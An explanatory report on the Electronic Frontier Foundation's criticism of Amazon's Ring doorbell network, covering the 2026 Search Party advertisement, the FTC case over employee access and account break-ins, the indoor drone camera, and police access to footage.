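# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Case Against Amazon's Ring Camera Network

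## The Super Bowl advertisement and what the EFF said about it

Ring is an American company that makes doorbell cameras and other home security cameras. Amazon has owned it since 2018. A Ring doorbell replaces the ordinary button by the front door. It detects movement, films whoever is there and sends the video over the household's Wi-Fi to Amazon's cloud servers, and the owner watches it on a phone. Ring also runs Neighbors, an app on which people post video clips and local alerts, including some about lost pets. In *Seeing Like a Doorbell*, an essay on the design of these devices, Ng put the number of active Ring doorbells in the United States at about ten million as of 2023.

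Jamie Siminoff founded Ring in 2013 as a crowdfunded start-up called Doorbot. It took its current name a year later, and Amazon bought it for about $1 billion, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the company at doc.surf. Siminoff left in 2023, and Ring scaled back its partnerships with police while he was away. He has been restoring them since he returned in 2025. He acknowledged to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that not everyone at Ring agreed with the change.

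The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US digital rights non-profit founded in 1990. The EFF (2020) describes its methods as impact litigation, policy analysis, grassroots activism and technology development. It has criticised Ring for years. Seven months before the Super Bowl, in *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* (2025), the EFF acknowledged that Ring had introduced end-to-end encryption, ended its formal police partnerships and closed the tool through which police asked customers for footage. But it accused the company of "pivoting back to being a tool of mass surveillance". Guariglia and Budington (2026) continued the EFF's criticism in November with *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, which urged customers to think twice about a flying Ring camera that patrols the inside of a house.

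### The advertisement

Ring's 30-second commercial, "Be A Hero In Your Neighborhood", ran in the third quarter of the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. It was the company's first Super Bowl advertisement, as Holman (2026) noted in *The New York Times*. Nearly 125 million people watched the game, according to *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* (Janjevic, 2026).

The advertisement promoted Search Party, an AI feature that checks footage from nearby outdoor cameras for a dog reported lost. Each camera's owner decides whether to share a clip. Ring had launched the feature in October 2025 and used the advertisement to announce that people without a Ring camera could now start a search too.

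The director, John Christopher Pina, built the spot around a montage of lost-pet posters from across the country and set it to Harry Nilsson's "Without You", according to Ads of Brands' *Miniac Partners With Ring on Super Bowl Ad* (2026). Pina's idea was that people have looked for lost pets the same way for generations and now have a better way. In the story, as Ingram describes it in *Building the Panopticon*, a little girl's new puppy goes missing, her father turns to the app, and doorbell cameras all over the neighbourhood activate. Siminoff narrates and appears with his own dog, Biscuit. He says that one photo posted in the app "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match". A box then forms around a dog on the screen with the words "Milo Match", according to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*.

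Siminoff also claims in the voice-over that the feature has reunited more than one dog a day with its family since launch. Amazon made the same claim in its announcement and named some of the dogs, including Nyx of Wichita, Kansas, whose owner found him within 15 minutes thanks to a neighbour's video. One a day comes to a few hundred dogs a year. By Amazon's count, Neighbors users posted more than a million reports of lost or found pets in the previous year. The feature had so far helped with a very small share of them, though it was only four months old and had been open only to camera owners. Amazon did not state how many searches people had started, so nobody outside the company can work out a success rate.

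The argument afterwards was mostly about an animated picture that appears 15 seconds into the advertisement, not about dogs. Ng describes the advertisement cutting from a text search bar to a single home, then to a drone's-eye view of a whole neighbourhood covered in glowing spots. Creative Good's *It's time to get rid of networked cameras* (2026) reproduces the frame, an aerial view of a suburb filled with blue circles showing the reach of each camera, above the words "Introducing Search Party". It was an odd image for a company that sells its cameras to individual households. The EFF (2026) made this point on Bluesky on 19 February, writing that part of the myth of Ring is that this is "MY camera on MY ...", and that the illusion dissolves when people see a map with a hundred connected cameras on it.

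Siminoff came to regret the picture. He told the technology journalist David Pogue in an interview (*The Ring Super Bowl Ad*) that he would have used the same moment to explain that a Ring customer gets an alert and chooses whether to respond. He also told *The New York Times* that the blue rings may have "triggered" people and that future advertisements would have fewer maps. The Verge's *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions* countered that graphics were not the problem.

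Siminoff did have a real misunderstanding to correct. Stuart Cameron, the police chief of Old Westbury on Long Island, told News 12 (2026) that the commercial made it look as if cameras "could just be accessed without people's consent", although sharing with his department is voluntary. But the caption Siminoff wished for covers only the sharing of a clip. The search itself starts before any alert goes out, on every eligible camera whose owner has not switched the feature off. The map gave viewers a fair idea of that part of Search Party.

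### The EFF's argument

Two days after the game, the EFF published *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer in Ring's Surveillance Nightmare* (2026), by Beryl Lipton. The short post is written to persuade, and it mixes things Ring has done with things Ring might do. Its argument has six steps.

1. **The advertisement previews searches for anything, people included.** Behind the lost dog, Lipton sees a future in which consumer devices use biometric identification, the recognition of an individual by bodily features such as the face, to "identify, track, and locate anything — human, pet, and otherwise". This is a prediction. The search in the commercial is for a dog.

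2. **Ring already has face recognition.** Its Familiar Faces feature scans the faces of people in front of a camera and matches them against faces the owner has saved. This is a fact. Lipton adds that the feature "could already run afoul" of laws in states that require explicit, informed consent before a company runs face recognition on someone, which is a legal opinion and a hedged one.

3. **Ring could join the two.** "It doesn't take much to imagine" the company combining face recognition with neighbourhood searches, Lipton writes. This is again a prediction, and the whole case turns on it. The post cites no plan of Ring's to do so.

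4. **Ring has a record of privacy violations.** In 2023 the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over the access it had given employees to customers' videos. Lipton also points to microphones that pick up sound from the street. The settlement and the microphones are both matters of fact.

5. **Police access is a regular part of Ring's business.** Lipton reports that Ring was courting police departments with free giveaways as early as 2016, that it gave police access to footage without warrants, a practice it claimed to cut off in 2024, and that it then formed partnerships with two police suppliers, Axon and Flock Safety. These are factual claims; "regular part of its business" is Lipton's summary of them. Ring and Flock cancelled their deal two days after the post, before the integration had launched.

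6. **Search Party is on by default.** An owner who does not want a camera to take part has to find the setting and turn it off, and the post gives instructions. This is a fact.

These facts make it more believable that Ring will search for people, but they don't prove it, and Lipton leaves the reader to connect them to the prediction. Familiar Faces is evidence that Ring has the technology a search for people would need. Because of the default setting, many cameras would already be enrolled if Ring changed what they look for. The history with employees and police is a response to the obvious objection that Ring says it won't do this and customers can trust it.

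The post's wording is loose in places. "This feature is turned on by default" comes directly after a paragraph on police requests, so a hurried reader could think that police access is on by default. Only the instructions that follow make clear that Lipton means Search Party. The original post also said that the new partnership allowed police to request footage directly from users "without a warrant", but the version on the EFF's site in June 2026 lacks those three words. The post is better without them. Police need no warrant to ask an owner for a video, just as they need none to ask a neighbour what he saw, and the phrase made a request sound like a seizure. The closing line warns of an overreach of the surveillance state "designed to catch us all in its net", but "designed" implies intent, which nothing in the six steps supports.

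Ring said the feature cannot do what critics feared. Its spokesperson Emma Daniels told The Verge that Search Party was "not capable of processing human biometrics" and, when pressed about tracking people, that the features "are not capable of that today", as Janjevic reported. Daniels had no knowledge of Ring building such a thing. Siminoff told News 12 that "right now" Search Party "is built just for dogs". These statements are about the present, so they do not rebut the EFF's prediction. An internal email from October 2025 weakens them further. In it, according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs*, Siminoff told staff that Ring was introducing the feature "first for finding dogs".

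Siminoff's more general defence is that customers control how they use Ring. When GeekWire asked him in 2025 how the company balanced the benefits of such features against privacy, he rejected the idea of a balance: "You give 100% control to your customers." This is a serious answer for camera owners who know where the settings are, but it does nothing for people walking past, who are not customers and have no settings to change. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts made the same complaint about Familiar Faces after the game. He had written to the company months earlier and summed up its reply as "They won't ask for your consent."

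Others besides the EFF also inferred that a tool for finding dogs could be used to find people. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove drew that inference from the commercial alone, arguing that technology companies tend to introduce a happy use first and that unhappy ones follow (Solove (2026), *Three TV Commercials Show What's Wrong with Big Tech, Privacy, and AI*). Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, told 404 Media that the advertisement was a clumsy attempt to "put a cuddly face on a rather dystopian reality". Many people drew the same inference within days, which suggests that the advertisement made it fairly obvious. But they were all reacting to the same 30-second advertisement, so their agreement is not independent evidence of what Ring intends.

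### Who said "panopticon"

A panopticon is a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which one unseen guard could be watching any inmate at any time. The word now also means surveillance that people must assume is always on.

In *All These Ring Cameras Are Creating a "Surveillance Nightmare," Critics Say*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins reported that the EFF was calling Ring's devices "the largest civilian surveillance panopticon in the history of the United States". The article is undated, but it mentions the end of the Flock deal, so it was written after 12 February.

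The EFF does not appear to have made the panopticon remark that Wilkins credits to it. The word "panopticon" is not in its post of 10 February. No other EFF page, and no EFF spokesperson quoted in the press, seems to have used the phrase, although someone at the organisation may have said it in a podcast or broadcast interview. Wilkins's punctuation also suggests that the remark is not a quotation. The article puts quotation marks around two other expressions it credits to the EFF, "surveillance nightmare" and "digital porch-to-police pipeline", but not around the panopticon line, which has no named speaker. Wilkins uses the word again at the end of the article without crediting anyone.

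In May 2021, almost five years before the line appeared in Futurism, Lauren Bridges argued in the *Guardian* that Ring was building the largest "civilian-installed surveillance network" the country had seen. Mozilla's *Amazon Ring Video Doorbell* (2023) lists her article among its further reading, under the headline "Amazon's Ring is the largest civilian surveillance network the US has ever seen". Futurism's sentence is nearly the same as that headline, with "panopticon" in place of "network". Other writers used the word the same month. Ingram called what the commercial showed a "panopticon-style" network, and Ng's essay has "distributed panopticon". Wilkins, or a source Wilkins relied on, probably combined the EFF's title with Bridges's claim, but this is a guess from the wording, and nobody involved has confirmed it.

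The change of wording also made the claim ambiguous. Bridges's "civilian-installed" means that civilians put up the cameras, but "civilian surveillance" could mean surveillance by civilians or of civilians, which would be measured differently.

The EFF has come closest to the phrase "the largest in history" in a remark that Mozilla quoted in its 2023 review of the doorbell. An unnamed EFF expert said that Ring had steadily been becoming "one of the largest surveillance apparatuses in the nation", a claim that is much easier to defend. Another privacy group, EPIC, has since gone further under its own name. *Stop the Surveillance State* (2026), its campaign sheet from April, calls the surveillance that Ring has made out of doorbells and security cameras "the country's largest".

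## What the cameras record and who at Ring could watch it

A Ring doorbell starts recording and alerts the owner when it detects movement or someone presses its button, according to the EFF's 2019 newsletter *Amazon's Ring Threatens Privacy*. It also records sound unless the owner has switched off the microphone.

Amazon (2022) told Senator Markey in a letter that Ring keeps no audio or video for customers without a subscription. For them, the doorbell is only a live camera. Subscribers' recordings stay in their accounts in Amazon's cloud until the owner deletes them or the storage period ends. That period is 180 days for the model in LinkdHome's *Ring Wired Doorbell Plus (Gen 2) Review*, and owners can choose a shorter one. Most video doorbells likewise send footage to the manufacturer's servers, and saving it often requires a monthly subscription, according to KRGV's *Consumer Reports*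 (2026).

### People who never agreed to it

Ring's motion trigger reacts to couriers and neighbours walking their dogs as well as to burglars, so the cameras record passers-by who have not accepted Ring's terms. The owner has accepted them, but can consent only for themselves. Ring leaves it to owners to follow the rules against recording beyond their own property. In a June 2022 letter to Amazon, Senator Markey quoted an earlier letter in which Amazon's vice president of public policy, Brian Huseman, conceded that Ring "does not … verify compliance" with those rules.

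The missing consent matters more for sound than for pictures, because American wiretapping laws restrict the recording of conversations. Some states require the consent of one person in the conversation, and others require everyone's. When two neighbours chat on the pavement, the doorbell's owner is not part of the conversation, so the owner's consent would not satisfy either rule. But the laws may not apply if people talking that close to a street have no reason to expect privacy. This is unsettled, according to *Smart Doorbells and the Legality of the Audio Recording Feature* (2026), an article about *State v. Burke*, in which a judge admitted audio from a Ring doorbell as evidence. The article cites a prosecutor, Emily Garrod, who worries that owners could be committing a crime just by leaving the audio feature on.

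In October 2021, as the EFF reported, a British judge found that the audio capabilities of several Ring cameras aimed at a communal car park violated the Data Protection Act. The judge ruled against the neighbour who had put up the cameras, and Ring was not a defendant.

People can't easily object to a recording they don't know about. The indicator lights on video doorbells are small, if present at all, and don't make clear whether the device is recording video, audio or both, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Video doorbells can still hear us, even when we can’t see them*. Someone out of the camera's sight may still be within range of the microphone.

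### How far the microphone reaches

In April 2022, Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, measured how close people have to be to a video doorbell for it to capture their conversation. beSpacific's *Video Doorbell Cameras Record Audio, Too* reproduces the organisation's description of the test, which covered the Ring Video Doorbell 3 and a competitor, the Arlo Ultra. Markey reported that the test found clear audio from up to 20 feet (6 metres) away, and Gizmodo Australia gave the same distance, "weather permitting". The EFF gave 25 feet, once the motion sensor has started a recording, and Fast Company Middle East gave 20 to 25 feet.

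None of these accounts describes how loudly people spoke or how noisy the street was, so the figure of about 20 feet is rough, but it is plausible. In LinkdHome's *Ring Video Doorbell (2nd Gen)*, a test of another Ring model, a person indoors could clearly make out normal speech from 7 metres (about 22 feet) away, though in a live conversation rather than a stored recording.

Microphones with a range of 20 feet can reach the pavement from a terraced house, but not from a house with a 30-foot front garden, so the EFF's claim that they pick up audio from the street is true of only some homes. Its example of an apartment building is more worrying, because a doorbell in an indoor corridor can record neighbours every time they leave home, and echoes may carry voices from beyond the camera's view. The device can also record its owners' voices through an open window.

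Markey asked Amazon how far away its products could capture audio. Amazon gave no distance, saying it depends on where the device is and the conditions around it. He also asked the company to stop recording audio by default. Amazon refused, arguing that a customer "who never visited the settings" might have no sound in an emergency. This is a fair point, but it weakens Amazon's other answer, that anyone can turn the audio off with an easy toggle. If many customers never open the settings, many microphones will stay on.

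### Who at Ring could watch

If the FTC is right, customers also had little control over their recordings for years. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, filed in federal court on 31 May 2023, chiefly alleges that Ring gave far too many of its own people access to customers' videos and stored those videos without encryption until 2019.

| Period | Who could watch customers' videos, according to the FTC |
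| --- | --- |
| Before September 2017 | Every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, whatever their job |
| From September 2017 | Customer service agents only with the customer's consent; hundreds of other employees and contractors as before |
| From early 2018 | Engineers only if they had a business need |
| From February 2019 | Most employees and contractors only with the customer's consent |

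Press reports were less precise about the dates. Barr (2023), in *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video*, dates the unrestricted access to "before 2017", which puts its end eight months too early.

The FTC alleged that until July 2017, no technical controls stopped Ring employees from downloading customers' videos and sharing them. Ring's handbook prohibited misuse, but the company gave no training in privacy or data security before May 2018. In one of the FTC's examples, an engineer working on floodlight cameras could open footage from inside customers' bedrooms.

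The worst abuse described in the complaint took place over about three months in the summer of 2017, when a male employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, both customers and colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom", often for an hour or more a day. When a female colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the matter further only after noticing that the man was watching nobody but "pretty girls". Ring then fired him.

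Other cases followed. In January 2018 an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her stored videos. A month later a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems to try to reach customers' footage. In May 2018 an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. In 2020 a whistleblower told Ring that a former employee had handed out Ring devices, secretly watched the videos they recorded and taken copies when he left in 2019.

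Ring learned of these incidents because people happened to report them. The FTC inferred that the company "has no idea" how many there were and that numerous others were "highly likely". This is a guess, though it seems reasonable given that Ring did not monitor access.

Some of the viewing was authorized work, in which employees and contractors labelled people and objects in customers' videos to train Ring's algorithms. The FTC alleged that before December 2017, Ring's terms did not tell customers that staff could review all their recordings for product development.

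Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, according to the FTC's announcement of the case. The period of unrestricted access came before the purchase, and the FTC alleged that Ring tightened its rules that month while making itself more attractive to buyers. But the last two incidents and the main wave of account break-ins happened under Amazon.

### The account break-ins

Outsiders carried out these attacks. In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from one website and tries them on another, which works on people who reuse passwords. In a brute force attack, a program guesses passwords over and over. Companies can make both much harder by limiting login attempts and asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

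According to the FTC, Ring was slow to do either despite repeated warnings. Outside researchers sent it four reports of the weakness between September 2017 and April 2019, including one from a person who had guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without Ring noticing. Ring accepted passwords as simple as "abcd1234". It did not offer two-factor authentication until May 2019, and fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year.

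The FTC alleged that attackers compromised the accounts of about 55,000 customers in the United States between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 of those accounts, linked to about 1,250 devices, the attackers took further action, such as opening a stored video, a live stream or the customer's profile. About 500 of those devices were models that Ring marketed for indoor use. At least 20 of the intrusions lasted more than a month.

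Some attackers also spoke through the cameras. They shouted racist slurs at children and sexually propositioned an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. One told someone, "Tonight you die." One child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy.

### What Ring admitted and what it had to change

Ring signed a settlement on 24 May 2023, a week before the FTC filed its complaint, so no court tested the evidence. A judge approved it on 16 June in the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Under its terms, Ring "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, apart from the facts that gave the court jurisdiction. The FTC's claim of "dangerously overbroad access", which the EFF quoted in its Super Bowl post on Ring, therefore remains an allegation.

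Ring paid $5.8 million, less than 1% of what Amazon had paid to buy the company. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds through 117,044 PayPal payments, or about $48 each (FTC, 2024).

Ring also had to delete the recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and annotated for research, along with the numerical face data it had collected before that date. It had to delete any algorithms developed from the annotated recordings too, unless that was technically infeasible. Ring must run a privacy and security programme for 20 years. It must log each time an employee opens a customer's recording, limit employees' access to what their jobs require, encrypt stored video and offer customers two-factor authentication.

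Employees may still watch recordings if the customer consents or if a warrant or other legal process requires it. Ring can also allow a review to investigate suspected crime, to defend its legal rights, or where it is "necessary or appropriate" to prevent harm or financial loss, which gives the company broad discretion. Only the account's users have to consent, so nobody needs to ask a neighbour who appears in the video.

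An outside assessor must check the programme after the first year and every two years after that. Ring must send the first assessment to the FTC but later ones only if the agency asks, and the order does not make any of them public. Customers therefore mostly have to trust Ring about who can access their footage now. Encryption could reduce how much they need to trust the company, and Wilmot (2026) reported in *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage* that Ring was about to introduce a new default.

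The order required Ring to email everyone who had an account before February 2018. In the email, Ring described the case as an allegation that "more employees and contractors than necessary" had access to stored videos, and attributed the improper viewing to "a limited number of employees" who had all since left. Ring said that "only a very small number" of employees could now access videos, and only in very limited circumstances. The court had approved this wording in advance, but it is more favorable to Ring than the complaint, in which the FTC argued that nobody knows how many employees misused their access. The email also doesn't mention the break-ins.

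The FTC's case is good evidence for the EFF's point that customers should not simply take Ring's word about privacy. But the conduct in the case ended by early 2020, and the resulting order has since changed the rules, so the case is weak evidence about who can watch a Ring video in 2026.

### A camera that flies indoors

On 10 November 2026 Ring announced the Drone Cam, a $249.99 indoor camera drone. It is due to ship on 27 January 2027 if the Federal Communications Commission approves it, according to Inquisitr's *Ring unveils $249.99 indoor camera drone and $999.99 patrol robot* (2026). KIRO 7's *'New era of security'* (2026) reports that the drone shoots 4K video. *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House* (Gil, 2026) describes a system called AI Pilot that maps the home's rooms, suggests points to patrol and steers around obstacles.

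The drone takes off to fly a preset route, to respond to a sensor or alarm, or to follow a user's command. In the EFF's post of 16 November, Guariglia and Budington called it "long-dreaded". Guariglia explained his objections the same week on a technology podcast, which is summarised in TWiT's *Is Amazon’s Ring Drone Cam a Privacy Risk?* (2026). He pointed to Ring's record of weak account security and abuse by employees, and to its long relationship with the police. He was also concerned that the maps could be valuable to marketers or to whoever obtained them in a data breach, and that Amazon had explained little about what it does with them.

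The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, had condemned the drone four days before the EFF did, along with a $999.99 patrol robot for businesses that Ring announced at the same time. The group warned of more opportunities for police spying and a loss of privacy for customers and employees at businesses that use the robot.

Ring's main safeguard is the dock, where the drone returns between flights and, according to the product page, "gives you privacy until you need it again". Siminoff presents the drone as an alternative to fixed cameras, which he says customers would never want in some spots. A camera that spends most of the day in its dock may well film less of family life than one on a bedroom shelf. But the dock does nothing about the maps, and it may not stop an intruder in the owner's account. The 2019 attackers could see only what a fixed camera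 was pointing at, while someone who took over a drone owner's account could perhaps send the camera from room to room, unless Ring requires another check before a flight.

The 2023 order applies to any internet-connected camera that Ring sells mainly for home use, so Ring has to test the drone for security weaknesses before launch and restrict its employees' access to the video. The order may not cover the map, however. It protects login details, payment numbers, and audio, video and photographic data, and a floor plan that software has worked out from a camera's surroundings is not clearly any of these.

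## How police obtained Ring footage from 2016 to 2024

By 2018, a police officer who wanted a recording from someone's Ring camera could ask the owner, ask Ring to hand it over because of an emergency, or serve Ring with a court order, usually a search warrant. Critics often group the first two as "warrantless access" because neither involves a judge, though owners can refuse only when police ask them directly.

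### When the owner agrees

An officer can go to a Ring owner's door and ask for footage. In 2018 Ring added an online alternative, Neighbors Public Safety Service, a version of the Neighbors app for police and other public agencies. The fullest account of the service is a December 2021 audit by New York University's Policing Project (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, *Ring Neighbors & NPSS*). Ring invited the audit, and a confidentiality agreement prevented the auditors from publishing some figures. But they interviewed dozens of employees, read three months of police requests and had final say over the text.

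From June 2021 Ring called the service's tool for seeking video Request for Assistance. It worked like this:

1. A detective or crime analyst wrote a request giving a case number, the type of incident, its address and a contact at the agency. The request could cover up to 12 hours and an area of between 0.025 and 0.5 square miles (about 16 to 320 acres).
2. Ring's staff checked the request against the company's rules and posted it on Neighbors, where users in the area could see it.
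3. Owners who wanted to help looked through their recordings from those hours and chose which to share. Police did not learn who had seen the post or ignored it.
4. The officer received the video, along with the owner's email address and the camera's street address.
5. The agency had 30 days to download the video before it disappeared from the agency's account.

Ring had no control over a clip once police had downloaded it. In a 2019 letter that Markey later quoted, Amazon's Brian Huseman wrote that Ring "does not impose requirements beyond law enforcement's own procedures". A department could keep the clip for as long as its own policy allowed. It could also forward the clip to other agencies without the owner's knowledge, as the EFF's Matthew Guariglia told The Intercept (2021). This weakened one of Ring's better safeguards. Ring had agreed to keep immigration and federal agencies off the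 service because they do not answer to local communities, but a local department could still send them clips. The process did not include notifying the people in the video.

### When Ring decides there is an emergency

The federal Stored Communications Act allows a company to give police a customer's recordings without a warrant or the customer's consent if it honestly believes that someone is at risk of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. Vantine quotes this provision in a post for the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology. The law does not require these disclosures, so Ring could insist on a warrant every time.

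Police describe the emergency in a written request, and Ring decides whether to act on it. In its guidelines for police, as of July 2026, Ring promises to notify the owner after an emergency disclosure unless it is prohibited from doing so or believes that notice could be dangerous or counterproductive. The guidelines set no limits on what police do with the footage later, however they obtained it.

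In June 2022 Markey asked Amazon what counts as an emergency and how many times Ring had shared recordings because of one. Amazon replied on 1 July that Ring had done so 11 times so far that year, according to *Senator Markey's Probe into Amazon Ring Reveals New Privacy Problems* (2022), a statement from the senator's office. Fortune reported in *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent* (2022) that the company had never given a figure before and did not identify the videos. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Ring Gives Videos to Police without a Warrant or User Consent* that Ring had not told the owners.

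Eleven disclosures in six months is very few for a company with more than ten million device users. But the answer left out every year before 2022, though Markey had not limited his question to that year, and no later count seems to be public. It is also unclear how many emergency requests Ring turned down, which would give some idea of how strict it is.

There is an obvious case for an exception when someone's life is in danger and a warrant would take too long. The EFF objects to letting the police and Ring decide what counts as an emergency. In January 2024 it was "deeply skeptical" that either could do so reliably. The 11 cases neither support nor refute this, because nobody outside Ring and the police knows what they were.

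### When a court orders it

To get a search warrant, police must show a judge probable cause, and the warrant must specify the information they want. They serve it on Ring rather than on the camera's owner. Ring can object if it considers the demand too broad. It tells the owner before handing anything over, unless it is legally prohibited from doing so or sees clear signs of illegal conduct involving its products. A subpoena, which usually involves no real review by a judge, gets police only account information such as a name, address and billing details.

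Ring publishes counts of these demands. The figures below come from its *Law Enforcement Information Requests*, which covers 2019, and *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021).

| Ring's response to search warrants | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provided everything requested | 287 | 830 |
| Provided part of it | 136 | 146 |
| Provided nothing | 113 | 634 |
| Total | 536 | 1,610 |

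The number of warrants tripled in a year, while the share that produced anything fell from 79% to 61%. Ring does not explain the fall, but some of the cameras may have belonged to people without a subscription, for whom Ring stores no video. The table doesn't show how many warrants produced video, since police can also use a warrant to get account information.

In February 2020 the EFF argued that cloud storage had removed a natural limit on how often police asked for footage. When recordings were stored in the owner's house, officers had to do the legwork of visiting each owner, who then learned what they wanted. With a warrant for the cloud provider, police could skip the visit. Ring's promise to notify owners, which it clarified during the audit, addresses the loss of notice but doesn't restore the limit that legwork imposed. An owner who turns on end-to-end encryption, however, can put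 the video out of Ring's reach.

### Free cameras and partnership agreements

In its Super Bowl post, the EFF wrote that Ring was courting police departments with free giveaways "as early as 2016". The evidence is a set of emails between Ring and the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which the EFF (2021) described in a letter to California's attorney general. The emails involved dozens of officers in several divisions and reached the chief's office. Ring usually asked an officer for a phone call, followed up with a free gift or a large discount, and then asked the officer to arrange community meetings or promote its products on social media.

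In 2016, Ring offered one police department nearly $3,000 worth of camera equipment for an investigation. That July, according to the EFF, Ring worked with an officer to distribute a code that gave his colleagues $50 off a camera, and offered him more free equipment as more people used the code. Gizmodo reported in *Cops Got Freebies to Sell Ring Doorbell Cameras*, citing the Los Angeles Times, that as many as 100 officers received free or discounted devices for persuading others to sign up.

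The EFF's letter called this "a broad scheme to improperly influence government officials". The LAPD appeared to deny that the arrangement broke its rules on paid endorsements, and a Ring spokesperson said the campaign had ended "years ago" (IAPP, *LAPD provided with free surveillance cameras for promotion*, 2021). The emails support the EFF's claim about giveaways, at least in Los Angeles, whether or not any officer broke a rule.

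Ring was working with police before 2016. Friedman and colleagues trace its work with the LAPD to May 2015, when the two launched a programme to provide doorbells to residents of the Wilshire Park neighbourhood. They found that in 2018 Ring gave free devices to police in Aurora for an operation against package thieves and donated several hundred in Newark, New Jersey. Ring also matched city subsidies for residents' cameras, up to $100,000. These programmes did not give police footage directly, but they increased the number of camera owners police could ask for it.

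The formal partnerships began in spring 2018. Departments that wanted the request tool signed a memorandum of understanding with Ring, and early versions had confidentiality clauses. Ring told at least one department not to show the public its police portal, sample request emails or the request process, because these "often contain sensitive investigative information". That is a good reason to withhold a particular request, but it doesn't justify hiding how requests work. The EFF complained in 2019 that Ring was drafting press statements and social media posts for its police partners. The auditors confirmed that Ring had written or approved departments' statements without anyone disclosing Ring's role.

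Ring dropped these agreements during the audit. It replaced them with public terms of service, released departments from the secrecy clauses and promised not to give police any more devices.

Ring's network of agencies grew quickly. Sixty-two joined in 2018, 696 in 2019 and 913 in 2020, and by December 2021 about 2,000 police agencies and nearly 400 fire departments used the service. In July 2022 Senator Markey's office put the number of law enforcement agencies at 2,161, "more than a five-fold increase" since November 2019. The total came from Ring, but the growth rate looks wrong. Markey's letter the month before had cited a newspaper report from August 2019, when Ring had about 400 police partners, and the increase may have been measured from then. By the auditors' figures, Ring had 758 agencies at the end of 2019, so the increase since November was probably closer to threefold.

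### The Los Angeles protest requests

Until June 2021, the request tool was called Video Request and worked through private emails. Ring sent each request only to owners in the chosen area who had recordings from the relevant hours. One of these emails became public because the EFF filed a records request with the LAPD. *Internal documents reveal Los Angeles police requested home surveillance footage*, from Georgetown University's Free Speech Project, reports that the department's reply was 316 pages long.

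A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against police violence began in Los Angeles within days. On the morning of 1 June, after one of the largest protests, Detective Gerry Chamberlain of the LAPD sent Ring owners a request for footage. At least one owner sent some within two hours. The LAPD redacted the subject of the request, so it is unclear whether it concerned the protests. But the EFF found that on 2 June the department announced its Safe L.A. Task Force to investigate crimes connected with the protests, and assigned Chamberlain's unit to it.

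The clearest evidence is an email that Chamberlain sent for the task force on 16 June. (The Intercept dated it 16 July, but the EFF and the New York University auditors both place it in June.) The email told owners that "individuals were injured & property was looted, damaged, and destroyed" during recent protests, and asked for copies of any video that could help identify those responsible. It said sharing was "entirely optional", above a large button that opened the Ring app.

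The LAPD blacked out the place, the date and the hours of footage it wanted. When the EFF asked which crime it was investigating, the department did not name one and replied that the task force had "used several methods in an attempt to identify those involved in criminal behavior". Ring spokesperson Yassi Shahmiri told The Intercept that Ring "expressly prohibits" police from using the tool to seek video of lawful activities, including protests. In Shahmiri's view, Chamberlain was looking for people responsible for theft, damage and injury.

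The EFF described the requests as "specifically targeting footage of Black-led protests". That overstates the purpose given in the detective's email, which asked for help with injuries and looting. But the EFF was mostly concerned about what else the police would receive. Someone who shares several hours of video to help catch a looter also shares footage of everyone who marched past. Because the LAPD redacted the requests, the public can't tell whether Chamberlain wanted ten minutes of video from outside one shop or a whole afternoon of protest.

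Friedman and colleagues read every Video Request from June 2020 and found no evidence that police had used the tool to seek video of protests themselves. Requests about crimes during protests were "quite rare". One concerned a driver who had deliberately hit demonstrators, and Ring rejected another because it lacked a case number. These findings are reassuring about police use nationwide, and are better evidence than a single email. The auditors still agreed with the EFF that the LAPD's request was broad, and they wanted police to name specific offences and limit the times and places they ask about.

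What the police did with any footage they received is unknown. The task force told the Los Angeles Times that it had used face recognition software to identify people it suspected of committing crimes during the protests. It could have run Ring clips through the same software, though nobody has shown that it did.

### Public posts from 2021

Ring (2021) announced on 3 June that police would have to post their requests publicly from the following week. Each request would appear in the Neighbors feed and stay on the agency's profile. Under this system, a Los Angeles resident could have read Chamberlain's request without a records request or a legal fight over redactions. Owners could still get email alerts about new posts.

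Ring also became stricter about vague requests. About 15% of the earlier requests the auditors examined did not make clear what crime police were investigating, and some asked only for video of suspicious activity. Most of the others concerned fairly serious crimes. Thefts from vehicles made up 25% of the total, shootings 16% and thefts from homes 11%, while vandalism accounted for 4%. Under the new rules, police had to name the type of incident and could use the same case number only twice, which made it harder to get around the 12-hour limit with repeated requests.

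In 2021, up to the time of the audit, police sent more than 20,000 requests and downloaded less than 100 hours of video in response, or fewer than 8,000 clips if each lasted 45 seconds. This is the best evidence that Ring's tool was not sending police a constant stream of footage. But the download total probably understates what police saw, because they could watch a video without downloading it, and owners shared "many more" videos than police saved. Ring would not let the auditors publish the number of videos shared.

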